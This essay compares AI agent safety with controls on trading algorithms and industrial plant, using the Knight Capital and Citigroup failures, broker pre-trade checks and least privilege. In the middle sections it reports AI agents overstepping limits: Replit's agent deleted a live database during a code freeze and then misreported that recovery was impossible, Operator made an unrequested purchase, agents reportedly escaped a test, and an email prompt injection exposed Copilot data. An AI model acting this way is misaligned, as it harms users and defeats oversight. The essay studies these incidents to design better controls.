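# Control or Intelligence: AI Safety Compared with Monitored Automation

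## The claim that control matters more than intelligence

AI safety is the study of how to keep artificial intelligence from causing serious harm through accidents, misuse or unintended behaviour. Much of the field's founding literature is about what would happen if machines became far more intelligent than people. Another line of thought starts from existing automation. Computer programs trade shares faster than a person can read a price, and automatic equipment regulates temperatures and pressures in refineries and power stations around the clock. Both can do great damage, yet most people accept them. A common explanation is that somebody monitors these machines, knows roughly what they will do and has limited what they can do. If so, AI may stay safe however intelligent it becomes, as long as people keep it under the same control.

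The idea also circulates outside universities. *We need AI governance, not superintelligence hype*, an opinion column in ITWeb, argues that an unreliable system with access, authority and too little oversight can cause major harm even if it has no ambitions of its own. *The AI race has a bigger risk than extinction*, in The Indian Express, treats whether people will keep the power to intervene as the deciding question. Whether older machines support such conclusions depends on how those machines work and what people actually do when they control them.

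### A trading program, a tank and an agent

A trading algorithm is a program that sends orders to an exchange according to rules that a firm has written or fitted to past data. A simple one might split an order for 100,000 shares into several hundred small purchases over an afternoon, so that the buyer's demand does not push up the price. A faster kind offers to buy and sell at the same time, earns the small difference between the two prices, and revises both offers within a fraction of a second when the market moves. Both kinds take in mostly prices and volumes, and their outputs are orders. A faulty rule is dangerous because it can produce thousands of bad orders before anyone reads the first report.

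An industrial controller, in the simplest case, holds one measurement at one value. Take a tank that drains at a varying rate and refills through a valve. A sensor measures the level *h*, and an operator chooses the desired level *r*, which engineers call the set point. At short intervals the controller computes the error, *e = r − h*, and moves the valve to the opening

*u = u₀ + K·e*

where *u₀* is the opening that balances the ordinary outflow and *K*, the gain, fixes how strongly the valve responds. Suppose the set point is 2.0 metres, the reading is 1.8, the ordinary opening is 40 per cent and the gain is 50 percentage points per metre. The controller then opens the valve to 50 per cent, the level rises, the error shrinks and the valve moves back towards 40. (Real controllers usually add a term for accumulated past error, which removes a small lasting offset.) Engineers call this feedback,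 because the result of each action returns as the next measurement. They can write down in advance how the device will respond to any reading. They can also see how it fails: if the sensor sticks at 1.8 metres, the valve stays at 50 per cent and the tank overflows, with the controller working exactly as its makers intended.

An AI agent is a system that uses a language model to pursue a task over many steps, through tools such as a command line, a browser or a payment account. A language model is a program that has learned from large amounts of text to produce more of it, including computer commands. Suppose a company asks an agent to pay the month's supplier invoices. The model produces a first command, perhaps to open the mailbox. Other software runs the command and returns the result to the model as text, and the model produces the next command. This repeats until the task is done or something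 stops it. If an invoice lacks bank details, the agent might search old correspondence, write to the supplier, or copy an account number from an unverified message, even though no programmer wrote those steps. *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) builds its definition on this feature, describing agents as software "capable of creating context-specific plans in non-deterministic environments", where the same action does not always have the same result.

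### What control consists of

Writers on AI often warn of "loss of control" without defining control. In *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026) try to fix this by drawing on cybernetics, the study of regulation in machines and living things. They define control as the ability to set plausibly attainable goals and reliably achieve them, provided the goals would not come about anyway. By this definition, nobody controls the sunrise, because it would happen anyway, and winning a fair lottery once is not control, because the winner could not do it reliably.

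To achieve a goal, a person or organisation needs what Chin and colleagues call a control loop, which repeatedly senses the surroundings, decides what to do, and intervenes. The tank's level sensor, formula and valve perform these three functions. The loop alone does not guarantee success. Whoever runs it must be able to set new goals when old ones fail, and the goals of its parts must not conflict. The loop also needs enough capacity to counter disturbances, a condition that the cyberneticist W. Ross Ashby named requisite variety in 1956. A heating system too weak for a blizzard fails this condition, as does a thermostat that takes one reading a year.

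The trading program and the agent also run loops. The people responsible for each machine run a second loop around it, in which they read screens, alarms and logs, judge whether the machine is behaving acceptably, and change its settings or switch it off. The argument from existing automation concerns this outer loop. Control over a machine here means the ability of those people to set what it may do, see what it is doing, and change or stop it in time. The time available varies widely between machines. A tank that takes twenty minutes to overflow gives a worker time to walk to the valve, but a trading program can ruin a firm in the same twenty minutes, so the firm has to automate part of the outer loop too.

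Chin and colleagues are concerned with a wider kind of control, over outcomes such as a reliable food supply. They point out that people can lose this control without any AI gaining it. Fabricated evidence, for example, could overwhelm a court even if every program that produced it obeyed its user. Showing that people can control each machine is therefore not enough to show that a society can control the outcomes those machines produce.

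Capability is what a system can accomplish, and it is a better term than "intelligence" for anything being measured. Autonomy is how much a system does without a person approving each step. Authority covers the actions a system has permission to take and the resources it has permission to use, whereas access is what it can technically reach, with or without permission. For example, the invoice agent may have authority to make payments below 5,000 dollars, but the password it uses to make them may give it access to the whole account.

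### The argument and its two readings

In its simplest form the argument runs:

1. Machines already act on money and on hazardous plant faster than people can.
2. Society accepts this because people monitor these machines, can predict them and limit what they do.
3. Monitoring, prediction and limits do not depend on how intelligent the machine is.
4. Therefore the safety of AI depends on extending the same control to it, and not on how intelligent it becomes.

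The opening premise is hard to dispute. The premise about acceptance is more doubtful, because people may tolerate a machine for reasons other than its safety, such as its losses falling mostly on the firm that runs it. People's acceptance also depends partly on controls that were added after failures. In the "flash crash" of May 2010, for example, American share prices collapsed and recovered within minutes. Automated trading probably contributed, and regulators introduced new curbs afterwards.

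The meaning of "depend" in the third premise also matters. A limit on the size of an order is the same whatever program sends the order, so in that sense it does not depend on intelligence. But it may not hold when a more capable system tries to get around it. Prediction seems harder to separate from capability than a limit does, since engineers can predict the tank controller largely because it is so simple. The conclusion also needs the premise, usually left unstated, that the people responsible for AI agents can limit, observe and stop them as plant operators and brokers do with their machines.

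People read the claim that control matters more than intelligence in two ways, which call for different evidence. The weak reading is that control is the most useful place to spend money and effort. Someone can accept this and still believe that rising capability makes everything more dangerous. The strong reading is that capability stops mattering once control is in place, so a system of any ability is equally safe behind the same barriers. One clear case of controls that held a weaker system but failed against a more capable one would refute the strong reading. It would not refute the weak reading, whose supporters might cite the case as a reason to spend more on control.

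A small piece of notation brings out the difference. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, write the "capability-control gap" as

*G(t) = C_AI(t) − C_control(t)*

where *C_AI* stands for the consequential capabilities of AI systems at time *t* and *C_control* for the combined capacity of developers, governments and technical safeguards to understand, constrain and interrupt them. The strong reading amounts to saying that a sufficient *C_control* stays sufficient whatever happens to *C_AI*. If safety depends on the gap, no level of control is sufficient for good. The authors concede that neither quantity has an agreed scale, and that a widening gap does not prove control inadequate, since safeguards may have margin to spare. So the formula cannot settle the dispute. It does show that one can reject the slogan "more capable AI, greater danger", as Sienicki and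 Sienicki do because autonomy, access and weak safeguards matter too, and still keep capability in the calculation.

### Power instead of intelligence

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor (2025) give the fullest defence of the claim in *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University. They call AI "normal" because they consider it comparable to electricity or the internet, in that it is transformative but slow to spread and open to human direction. They regard AI as a tool that people can and should keep under their control without drastic policies or technical breakthroughs.

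Narayanan and Kapoor argue that species, let alone machines, cannot be placed on one well-defined scale of intelligence, and that intelligence is the wrong property to focus on anyway. They focus on power, which they define as the ability to modify one's environment. Modern people differ little biologically from their distant ancestors, but knowledge and tools have given them enough power to alter the planet's climate. On this view, the worry about advanced AI is that rising capability may give AI systems more and more power, which may in turn lead to a loss of human control. They write that whether the capability counts as superhuman is irrelevant.

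Preventing the outcome requires breaking one of the links. According to Narayanan and Kapoor, people who fear superintelligence have largely given up on keeping power away from very capable systems. These people rely on alignment, the effort to make a system's behaviour match human intentions, so that even a powerful system does no harm. Narayanan and Kapoor instead recommend accepting that capability will probably rise indefinitely and stopping it from turning into power. In the terms above, a system's authority and access should not grow merely because its capability has.

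Narayanan and Kapoor emphasise control partly because they doubt alignment as a defence. A model asked to write a persuasive email may have no way to tell whether it is for a marketing campaign or a fraud, because the harmful purpose may exist only in the attacker's own software, which combines this step with others. Email filters and limits on account access work where the damage would occur, and they do not require the model to judge the sender's purpose. Narayanan and Kapoor apply similar reasoning to systems that might act against their users' intentions. A robot that broke traffic laws to fetch paperclips quickly would never be trusted with anything important, since organisations hand over consequential decisions only after good performance on lesser ones. A system might behave well during tests and badly afterwards, and they acknowledge that researchers have seen some deception in leading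 models. They treat deception as an engineering problem and expect better AI to help detect it.

The other part is a catalogue of controls. Public discussion, they complain, dwells on two extremes. Alignment delegates safety decisions to the AI while it operates. A human in the loop, in the strict sense of a person who must approve every action, removes much of the benefit of automation, so that the person ends up approving without reading or a less careful competitor wins. Between the extremes lie many arrangements:

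- audits before and during use, and monitoring that calls in a person when behaviour departs from what the operator expects;
- fail-safes, which return a malfunctioning system to a harmless condition, and automatic halts when a measurement crosses a threshold;
- the security principle of least privilege, which gives each program only the access its task requires;
- actions that people can reverse, and simpler, more reliable AI systems that check more capable ones.

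On this account, few tasks need superhuman speed, and people can keep control of those too. To control a nuclear reactor, for example, engineers build narrow automatic tools for the parts that must be fast, and people keep control of the whole.

Narayanan and Kapoor's case for control relies on limits to certain AI abilities, so it does not show that intelligence is irrelevant. They call the control problem much more tractable if AI systems will not be meaningfully more capable than people working with AI assistance, and especially if fears of superhuman persuasion prove unfounded. In 2025 they predicted that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people, particularly in teams, at forecasting political events or at persuading people to act against their own interests. Both predictions are about capability, and tests could prove both wrong.

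Their later writing is even closer to the weak reading. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke out of a test and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents*, Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) argued that known control methods would have prevented the attack, and that further investment in control will probably achieve more than further investment in alignment. They also wrote that control of agents is not a solved problem, that it will keep pace with capability only if companies invest enough in it, and that they had been too confident that companies would take basic precautions. Their position therefore requires that control methods improve as agents do and that operators apply them. The objection that capability erodes control applies to the first condition. Whether the second is met depends on market pressure and legal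 requirements.

### Ceding control, and choosing how much to cede

Mitchell and colleagues at Hugging Face reach a related conclusion from the user's perspective. They rank AI systems by how much the model controls what a program does. At the lowest level, the software only prints the model's output. At successive levels above that, the model chooses between two paths, picks a tool and its settings, or decides which step comes next and when to stop. At the highest level, it writes and runs new code. Users give up more control at each level, and they argue that risk grows as a result. For example, an agent that can use its owner's bank account to shop can also empty the account.

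Their evidence comes from research, product descriptions and news reports, sorted under headings such as privacy, safety and efficiency, and they don't count incidents at different levels of autonomy. They also accept that autonomy can have benefits, since an accurate agent may save more time the more it does alone. It is hard to tell exactly which systems they oppose. They condemn systems that write and execute code "beyond predefined constraints", but the top row of their table covers any system whose model creates and executes new code. Coding agents do this routinely, often inside a closed environment that their operators have restricted. If the constraints make the difference, then the danger lies in what surrounds the code, which fits the claim that control matters more than intelligence.

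In *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025) argue that a developer can choose how much control to cede to an agent. They define autonomy as the extent to which an agent is designed to operate without user involvement, and they separate it from capability. To illustrate the difference, they change only the user's role while the agent keeps the same model, tools and computer and receives the same request for a report on the economic impact of generative AI in the United States.

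| Level | User's role | What the agent does | What the user can still do |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | Suggests searches, summaries and code | Direct the whole job |
| 2 | Collaborator | Drafts a plan and carries out its share | Edit the plan, take over any task |
| 3 | Consultant | Plans and works, asking for advice | Comment, pause, request changes |
| 4 | Approver | Works alone until it meets an obstacle or a consequential action | Approve, refuse, supply passwords |
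| 5 | Observer | Delivers the finished report | Read the logs, use an emergency off-switch |

The table supports the claim by showing that a very capable agent can work under close direction, but it doesn't show that this direction does much to reduce risk. Feng and colleagues judge an agent that needs a single, simple approval before it can earn money to be about as risky as one that earns money entirely alone.

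Other researchers tie autonomy and capability more closely together. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) summarises a 2023 scheme by Morris and colleagues, who expect higher levels of autonomy as capability advances. A framework in *Separating Capability from Permission* (2026) rates what an agent can do and what an organisation allows it to do on separate scales, and the capability rating informs the permission without determining it. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025) adds that an agent gains autonomy only as outside direction becomes rarer or weaker.

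The test that Feng and colleagues propose for autonomy also makes it depend on capability. An evaluator first lets the agent attempt a set of tasks alone. If it falls short of a chosen success rate, the evaluator adds approvals, then advice, then closer collaboration, until the agent passes. The least human involvement it needs to pass determines its autonomy level. A more capable model will tend to pass with less help, so its measured autonomy rises even if nobody has changed the design. A developer can still require more involvement than the test shows is necessary. But as models improve, that involvement contributes less to finishing the task, and the developer has to justify it on grounds of safety alone.

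## Limits on what a system may do

The simplest kind of control compares each action a machine proposes with a limit and blocks any that exceed it. The check does not depend on how the machine reached its decision, so it offers the best case for the view that control need not depend on intelligence. American law has required stockbrokers to use such limits since 2011. In two well-documented failures of these limits, a firm lost tens or hundreds of millions of dollars within an hour, although nobody meant any harm.

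### An order's path to the exchange

Most investors must send orders to an exchange through a broker, and some use programs that send orders through the broker's systems too fast for an employee to review them first. In November 2010, six months after the flash crash, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American securities markets, adopted Rule 15c3-5 to make brokers responsible for these orders and for their own trading. The rule, *17 CFR § 240.15c3–5* in the Code of Federal Regulations (2011), requires controls "reasonably designed" to reject certain orders before they reach an exchange. Traders call these automatic tests pre-trade checks.

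Suppose a customer's program sends an order to buy 2,000 shares at up to $25.20 each, while the market price is $25.00. With invented thresholds, the broker's software might test it like this:

- **Size.** The order is worth $50,400 and the broker's cap is $100,000 an order, so it passes.
- **Price.** The broker rejects any offer to buy at more than 5 per cent above the market. This one is 0.8 per cent above, so it passes.
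- **Duplicates.** The software looks for identical orders in quick succession. It finds none, but if the program had sent the same order forty times in a second, the broker would have reason to reject the rest.
- **Credit.** The broker allows this customer $10 million of exposure. The customer's positions and unfilled orders already come to $9.97 million, and the new order would take the total to $10,020,400. The software rejects it.

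The rule contains no figures of this kind. It asks for "appropriate" thresholds, which the broker must set in advance for each customer and for the firm as a whole. The broker must also restrict access to people and accounts it has approved. The financial checks must stay under its "direct and exclusive control", so that a customer in a hurry cannot loosen them. (A broker may hand some of the regulatory checks to a customer that is itself a registered broker, but it remains responsible for them.)

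Each test compares a few numbers, and the broker does not have to understand the customer's strategy. But somebody has to choose sensible thresholds, every order has to pass through the check, and a breach has to stop the order automatically.

### Knight Capital, 1 August 2012

Knight Capital Americas, a broker in New Jersey, accounted for about a tenth of all trading in listed American shares. One of its main systems, a router called SMARS, split large "parent" orders into smaller "child" orders for the exchanges. Knight settled the SEC's case without admitting or denying the findings in the order, *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013).

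The trouble started with an old function in SMARS called Power Peg. A counter stopped it from sending child orders once it had filled the customer's parent order. Knight stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but left it on the servers. In 2005 Knight moved the counter to an earlier point in the program without testing whether Power Peg still worked. After that, if anything activated Power Peg, it would keep sending child orders even after the parent order was filled.

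In July 2012 Knight was preparing for a New York Stock Exchange programme for small investors' orders, due to begin on 1 August. Knight's new code was meant to replace Power Peg, and it reused the flag (a yes-or-no marker on an order) that had once switched Power Peg on. Knight began installing the code in stages on 27 July, but a technician failed to copy it to one of the eight SMARS servers. Knight had no written procedure requiring a second technician to check the work, and nobody noticed the mistake.

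From about 8:01 a.m. on 1 August, an internal system sent a group of Knight's staff 97 emails that referred to SMARS and an error described as "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, staff did not generally read them, and nobody acted on them before the market opened at 9:30.

Seven servers then handled the new orders correctly, but the eighth ran Power Peg. While trying to fill 212 customer orders, SMARS sent millions of child orders and made 4 million trades in 154 stocks over about 45 minutes, or nearly 1,500 trades a second. Knight's technicians searched for the fault while the system kept trading. In trying to fix it, they at one point removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working, which set off Power Peg on those servers as well. By the time Knight stopped the orders, it had bought about $3.5 billion of shares it did not want and sold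 about $3.15 billion of others it did not own. It lost more than $460 million on these positions.

Knight did have limits. Several systems checked orders before they reached SMARS, but Knight had no adequate check on the orders SMARS sent to the market. Comparing the orders going in with those coming out would have exposed the fault. Knight capped order prices at 9.5 per cent from the best available quote, but the cap did not apply to opening-auction orders that arrived before the opening, and the 212 were of this type. The unmatched trades collected in an internal account with a $2 million limit, but Knight had not connected that limit to the software that sent orders, and the unwanted positions came to more than 3,000 times the limit. Knight also had no firm-wide capital threshold that would automatically stop orders.

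Rule 15c3-5 was already in force when this happened. Knight's compliance staff had reviewed the firm's controls and judged them sufficient, largely by listing them and confirming that each worked. They did not consider what would happen if SMARS itself malfunctioned. In October 2011, another desk had lost nearly $7.5 million by trading on leftover test data. The SEC found that Knight had fixed that fault without considering whether its other systems could also send erroneous orders. Knight agreed to pay a $12 million penalty in what the SEC (2013) announced as its first enforcement action under the rule.

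### Calculating the worst case

When limits do stand between a program and the market, a firm can work out the most it stands to lose. Take a program that can send at most 10 orders a second, each capped at $50,000 and at 5 per cent from the market price. One order can then lose at most $2,500 against that price, and the loss *L* after *t* seconds satisfies

*L ≤ 10 × $50,000 × 0.05 × t = $25,000 × t*

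If somebody halts the program after one minute, it has lost at most $1.5 million. After 45 minutes the figure is $67.5 million.

The sum ignores later price movements. After 45 minutes the program might hold $1.35 billion of shares, and a further fall of 5 per cent would cost another $67.5 million. The program's own orders may also move the market price, which would move the band of prices that the check allows. Knight's trades made up more than half the volume in 37 stocks whose prices moved by more than 10 per cent.

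Caps on single orders and on their rate therefore let losses grow until someone stops the program. A cap on the running total stops trading even if nobody is watching. If the broker refuses further orders once the program has traded $20 million in a day, trading at the fastest rate ends after 40 seconds, with at most $1 million lost at the moment of trading. The firm has to choose carefully which total to cap. Knight's unwanted purchases and sales nearly cancelled out, so a limit on the difference between them would have counted only about $350 million, although the positions came to $6.65 billion.

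Under its assumptions, the calculation holds for any program, however capable, and this is where the strong reading of the control argument is most convincing. The calculation assumes that the program has no other route to the market and cannot change the thresholds.

### Citigroup, 2 May 2022

Some limits only prompt a person to reconsider an action, rather than block it. That difference cost Citigroup Global Markets Limited, the bank's London trading arm, $48 million. According to the *Final Notice* (2024) from Britain's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), a trader there wanted to sell $58 million of European shares to offset a client's trade. The trader typed 58 million into the field for the number of units of a share index, instead of the field for the value in dollars. A unit was worth more than $7,600, so the system prepared to sell $444 billion of shares.

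The trader checked the size of the basket but looked at only one figure, which normally showed the basket's value. An outside data feed was unavailable, so the software had substituted −1 for the price of the index. The screen displayed −58,000,000, which looked right.

The order system had two kinds of limit, according to the *Final Notice* (2024) from the Prudential Regulation Authority, the part of the Bank of England that supervises major banks and investment firms. A hard block stopped an order, and the trader could not override it. A soft block stopped an order only until the trader dismissed it, so in practice it was a warning. The basket produced 711 messages in a single pop-up window, 65 about hard blocks and 646 about soft ones, with only 18 lines visible at a time. The trader overrode all the soft blocks at once without scrolling down. A second window displayed the value of what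 remained of the basket, about $196 billion, and the trader clicked "OK".

| What happened to the orders | Number | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Trader entered the basket | 349 | $444bn |
| Hard blocks cancelled some | 58 | $248bn |
| The execution system did not accept some, because of missing data or closed markets | 7 | $7bn |
| Controls suspended some after trading had begun | 242 | $163bn |
| The rest stayed open until the trader cancelled the basket | 42 | $24.6bn |

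(The last two amounts fall $1.4 billion short of the $189 billion that went forward for execution, which matches the amount sold.)

The trader noticed the error and cancelled the basket at 9:10, 14 minutes after sending it. By then, Citigroup had sold $1.4 billion of shares, and several European share indices had dropped sharply for a few minutes. The damage would have been far greater if the trader had not chosen an algorithm that spread the sales over the whole day. The two regulators fined the firm a total of about £61.6 million.

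The hard blocks stopped 58 orders from reaching the market, but the main one applied to each stock separately, at $2 billion. A basket of 349 orders, each just under that limit, could have totalled nearly $698 billion, more than the trader's mistake. London had no hard block on the total value of a basket. Citigroup's New York desk had used one since 2013, set at $4 billion on the day of the error, and the FCA concluded that the same control in London would have cancelled the whole basket. London did have a soft block at $100 million on the total, but it only gave the trader another warning to dismiss, and because of the missing data, the warning could not give the basket's value. A firm can design a check to refuse the order when the data it needs is missing.

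Firms use soft blocks because a hard limit must be high enough to allow the largest legitimate trade they might want to make. The $4 billion hard block that Citigroup added in London after the incident is about 69 times what the trader meant to sell, so a mistaken basket of $3 billion would get past it. A tighter limit would catch more mistakes but also block more legitimate trades. For trades between the soft and hard limits, a firm might require a second person's approval, which takes time but prevents the person who made the mistake from clicking past the warning.

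A firm may also loosen a threshold and then fail to review it. Citigroup had a control that suspended trading in a stock after its price moved by 5 per cent. In March 2020, when the pandemic made prices volatile, Citigroup raised this threshold to 15 per cent, and nobody reviewed it for two years. On the day of the error, the control suspended only eight orders. Within four days, Citigroup had restored the 5 per cent threshold and cut the limit for each stock from $2 billion to $250 million.

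### Least privilege

Least privilege, one of the controls on Narayanan and Kapoor's list, is an older version of the same idea from computer security. Restricting a program's access limits the damage that a fault or an intruder can do. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (Qi, Li and colleagues, 2026), a survey of safety methods, includes least privilege in its basic design for an AI agent, along with narrowly scoped passwords and sandboxes, which are closed environments where code can run without reaching anything else.

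The invoice agent has authority to pay up to $5,000, but it has access to the company's whole bank account. The company could close this gap by restricting the agent's access. With a read-only credential for the accounting database, the agent could look up invoices, but the database would reject any command to change a record. The company could keep the agent's money in a separate account holding $40,000, with a bank limit of $5,000 on each payment. It could also restrict payments to an approved list of existing suppliers and have a member of staff add new ones. If the bank enforces the payment limit and the supplier list, and the account has no overdraft, the worst the agent can do before someone refills the account is send $40,000 to the wrong suppliers, all of them known to the company.

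In these arrangements, the bank or the database blocks unauthorized actions, so an unauthorized payment fails even if the model misreads an email or follows a command that a fraudster has hidden in one. The company has to work out in advance which permissions the job needs. This is tedious, and the company may not know what is needed until the agent has tried the job.

### An instruction and a technical limit

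Many people who use agents rely on telling them what not to do. In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, a software investor, was building an application with Replit's AI coding agent. He had declared a code freeze and repeatedly told the agent to change nothing without his permission. The agent still deleted the application's live database, which held records on more than a thousand executives and companies. It then told Lemkin, wrongly, that he could not restore the data.

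The freeze was only an instruction given in a conversation. The agent had no authority to delete the database, but it had valid credentials, so the database carried out the command. Replit's chief executive apologised and announced that the company would automatically separate development databases from those serving live applications. This separation lets the database enforce the prohibition. An agent with access only to a test copy may still ignore a freeze, but it can delete only that copy.

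In a smaller incident earlier that year, Geoffrey Fowler, a columnist at The Washington Post, asked Operator, an OpenAI agent that worked through a web browser, to find cheap eggs that he could have delivered. Although Fowler had not asked it to buy anything, Operator used his stored payment card to buy a dozen through a grocery delivery service for about $31. OpenAI had designed Operator to ask for confirmation before a purchase and acknowledged that this safeguard had failed. The safeguard put a human in the loop for spending, but it relied on the agent to recognise when to stop and ask. A bank that held every charge until Fowler approved it would have asked him even if the agent did not.

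Instructions still have some value because agents follow them most of the time, and a person can state in one sentence what would take weeks to turn into permissions. But an instruction makes a harmful action less likely without limiting how much harm the action could do, and a calculation like the one for the trading program needs that limit.

### Orders and commands

Brokers can write good limits partly because an order has only a few fields, such as the stock, the quantity, the price, whether to buy or sell, and the account. Every possible order is a combination of these values, so a broker can define the bad ones in advance. A hard block on basket value could stop the order that resulted when a Citigroup trader confused two boxes on a screen, whether or not anyone had foreseen that mistake.

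A command line has no such fixed form. Someone who wants to prevent an agent from deleting files might block the usual deletion command, but the agent can also lose a file's contents by saving another file under the same name, restoring an old backup, or running a long script that includes one of these steps. It may do any of these as an ordinary part of its work, without trying to get around the block. The harm a command does also depends on where it runs. Emptying a table is routine on a test database, but doing so on a live one may put the company out of business.

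In a web browser, clicking a button labelled "Continue" may turn a page or complete a purchase, depending on the site. Steps that are acceptable individually can also be unacceptable in combination. For example, if an agent is allowed to read a confidential document and to write public comments, a filter that examines one step at a time will let it do one after the other, even though the comment could reveal the document's contents.

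Designers can recover some of the simplicity of an order in two ways. One is to place the limit on the resource. A database administrator does not have to list all the ways to delete a table if the agent's account has no permission to delete anything. The other is to replace the open-ended tool with a narrow one. Instead of a browser logged in to the bank, the invoice agent could get a single function that takes a supplier number, an invoice number and an amount. The agent's reasoning would be unrestricted, but it could act only by filling in those three fields. The company's software could then compare them with its records, much as a broker checks an order.

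This restriction removes part of what people want agents for. If a supplier has changed banks, or has sent one invoice for two deliveries, the agent cannot use the three-field function to handle the matter and must pass it to a person. An agent with a browser and full access to the account could probably deal with it. Coding agents are harder to limit because their job is to write and run arbitrary commands. The practical limit for them is usually a sandbox, which restricts what the commands can reach without checking the commands themselves.

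### Fixed rules and language-model filters

When nobody can define the bad actions in advance, a developer may have a second language model judge whether each proposed action is acceptable. This filter can assess things that no list of fields captures, such as whether a draft email gives away a client's plans. It can also be wrong in ways that nobody can list beforehand.

In *Type-Checked Compliance*, Rashie (2026) argues that filters of this sort are unfit for financial orders and proposes a deterministic check, which always gives the same answer to the same input. Compliance staff write a policy in English, such as "no trade may exceed 10 per cent of available capital". An AI system translates it into Lean, a programming language for proofs that a computer can verify. When an agent proposes a trade, the software tries to prove that the trade satisfies the policy, and it releases the trade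 only if the proof succeeds.

For a rule like the 10 per cent limit, the advantage over a language model is real, but ordinary arithmetic offers the same advantage. If a filter misses one bad order in a thousand and a faulty program sends ten bad orders a second, an average of 36 get through in an hour. That average assumes the filter's mistakes are independent. If the program repeats one order, the filter may pass it every time. A language-model filter also has to read text that outsiders may have written. Qi and colleagues cite a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, since repaired, in which a specially written email could expose confidential data without the user doing anything. A filter that reads such an email may be vulnerable to the same trick, but a comparison of two numbers is not.

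Rashie also claims that a filter with a 99.9 per cent success rate would breach the "direct and exclusive control" that Rule 15c3-5 requires. This looks like a misreading, because the phrase concerns who runs the checks, and the rule requires controls "reasonably designed" to stop bad orders, not certain to stop them. Rashie also presents the rule as a response to Knight's losses, although the SEC adopted it 21 months before them. Rashie does identify a weak point in the proposal, which is the translation of rules from English. A proof establishes only that a trade satisfies the formal rule, so if the translation misstates what the compliance officer meant, the software will enforce the mistake.

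Fixed checks can cap the damage wherever a number or a list defines it, and a language model can then look for suspicious actions within those caps. A developer who uses only the language model knows roughly how often it errs, but not how much damage one error could do.

### Measuring a limit

A count of incidents may be poor evidence of whether a limit works or of what the agent behind it is like. *TradeGauntlet* (Nandi, Bose and colleagues, 2026) therefore measures three things separately in a simulated share market. Detection is how often surveillance software flags a trader's conduct. Prevention is how much a trader can still gain from moving prices once a control is in place. Cost is how much the control hampers legitimate trading, including through false alarms.

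Their tests of two Anthropic models, Claude Haiku 5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5, show why the separation is useful. In one set of sessions, the models had to offer to buy and sell the same asset, and the only misconduct alerts came from a model trading with itself. Without any control or reminder, Sonnet did this in 10 of 30 sessions. A one-sentence reminder about conduct reduced this to 2 of 30. A gate, the researchers' term for a check that can reject an order before it reaches the market, reduced it to zero.

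Sonnet triggered no alerts because the gate rejected 16 orders that would have traded against its own, not because the model had learned to avoid placing them. The gate also reduced Sonnet's completed two-sided trading by about 15 per cent. Most of its 89 rejections came from a different rule, which limited the number of prices at which the model could have orders waiting. A company running such an agent would want to know that most rejections were unrelated to the problem it had observed. Haiku rarely traded with itself even without the reminder, and the reminder reduced its trading with no detectable benefit. These were short simulated sessions with two models from one company, so the percentages may not carry over to real markets.

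### Agents with brokerage and payment accounts

Nandi and colleagues report that brokers now let agents place and cancel orders in customers' accounts. They cite the American retail broker Robinhood, which has published instructions for trading through an agent. Rule 15c3-5 applies to a broker that gives "a customer or any other person" access to an exchange, so the broker's pre-trade checks should cover these orders like any others.

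However, the credit threshold exists to protect the broker and the market from a customer's losses, not to protect the customer. An agent that misunderstands a request and puts its owner's entire savings into one company could pass the size, price, duplicate and credit tests, because a customer is entitled to do that. The owner needs a tighter limit, such as a separate account with a small balance or a list of permitted investments, but the rule does not require the broker to offer one.

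The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which oversees American brokers, has begun to address AI agents but has not set numerical limits. According to a note by the law firm Sidley, *FINRA Issues 2026 Regulatory Oversight Report* (2025), FINRA suggested that autonomous agents may need new oversight, including tracking their actions and restricting the systems they can reach. FINRA also expects firms to work out their legal obligations before they deploy generative AI.

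Payment companies are in some ways better placed to limit agents, because a card network already approves or declines every transaction before money moves. In April 2025 Visa and Mastercard both announced schemes for purchases by AI agents. The agent receives a token, a substitute for the card number that the network can tie to that agent. Visa said cardholders would set spending limits and conditions. The network can decline a payment that breaks those conditions, whatever the agent has concluded its owner wants. It has less basis for declining a payment that meets them. Fowler's eggs, bought for $31 from a shop he already used, would have met almost any conditions he was likely to set.

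## Separate safety systems in industrial plant

A broker can judge most orders by the figures on them, but a safety limit in a fuel depot has to take account of the current state of the equipment. Opening a valve by the same amount refills a half-empty tank but makes a full one overflow, so the limit needs a correct measurement of the tank's level. If the tank controller's sensor sticks, a limit that relies on the same sensor will never take effect.

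Engineers deal with this by adding a safety instrumented system, which has its own sensor, logic and valve. Its only purpose is to bring the plant to a safe state, a condition in which people can leave it alone without further harm. On a tank, the system might consist of a float switch near the top and a second inlet valve, which a spring closes unless an electric current holds it open. When the liquid lifts the float, the switch cuts the current and the valve closes. Engineers call this a trip. A power cut also closes the valve, so it stops production but does not cause a spill.

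### Why the two systems are separate

Separation mainly guards against a single fault that both creates a danger and disables the protection against it. It also keeps the protection simple. Operators retune an ordinary controller, move its set points and update its software to get more out of the plant. If the safety functions were part of the same program, someone would have to recheck them after every change. In *Separating Safety and Control Systems to Reduce Complexity*, Wassyng, Lawford and Maibaum distinguish the complexity of a problem from the complexity of the program that solves it. Running a distillation column efficiently is a complex problem for any program, but closing a valve at a certain level is simple, so engineers can very thoroughly check a device that does only that.

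A separate safety system costs money, needs regular testing and sometimes trips when nothing is wrong. A false trip can stop production for hours, which gives staff who don't trust the system a reason to bypass it.

### Integrity levels

Safety engineers rate the reliability of a safety system with a safety integrity level, or SIL. The International Electrotechnical Commission uses these levels in two standards, IEC 61508 for safety equipment in general and IEC 61511 for process industries such as oil and chemicals. If a plant needs the system to act no more than about once a year, the level depends on the system's average probability of failing when needed.

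| Level | Probability of failure when needed | Factor by which it reduces accidents |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 10 | 10 to 100 |
| SIL 2 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 | 100 to 1,000 |
| SIL 3 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 | 1,000 to 10,000 |
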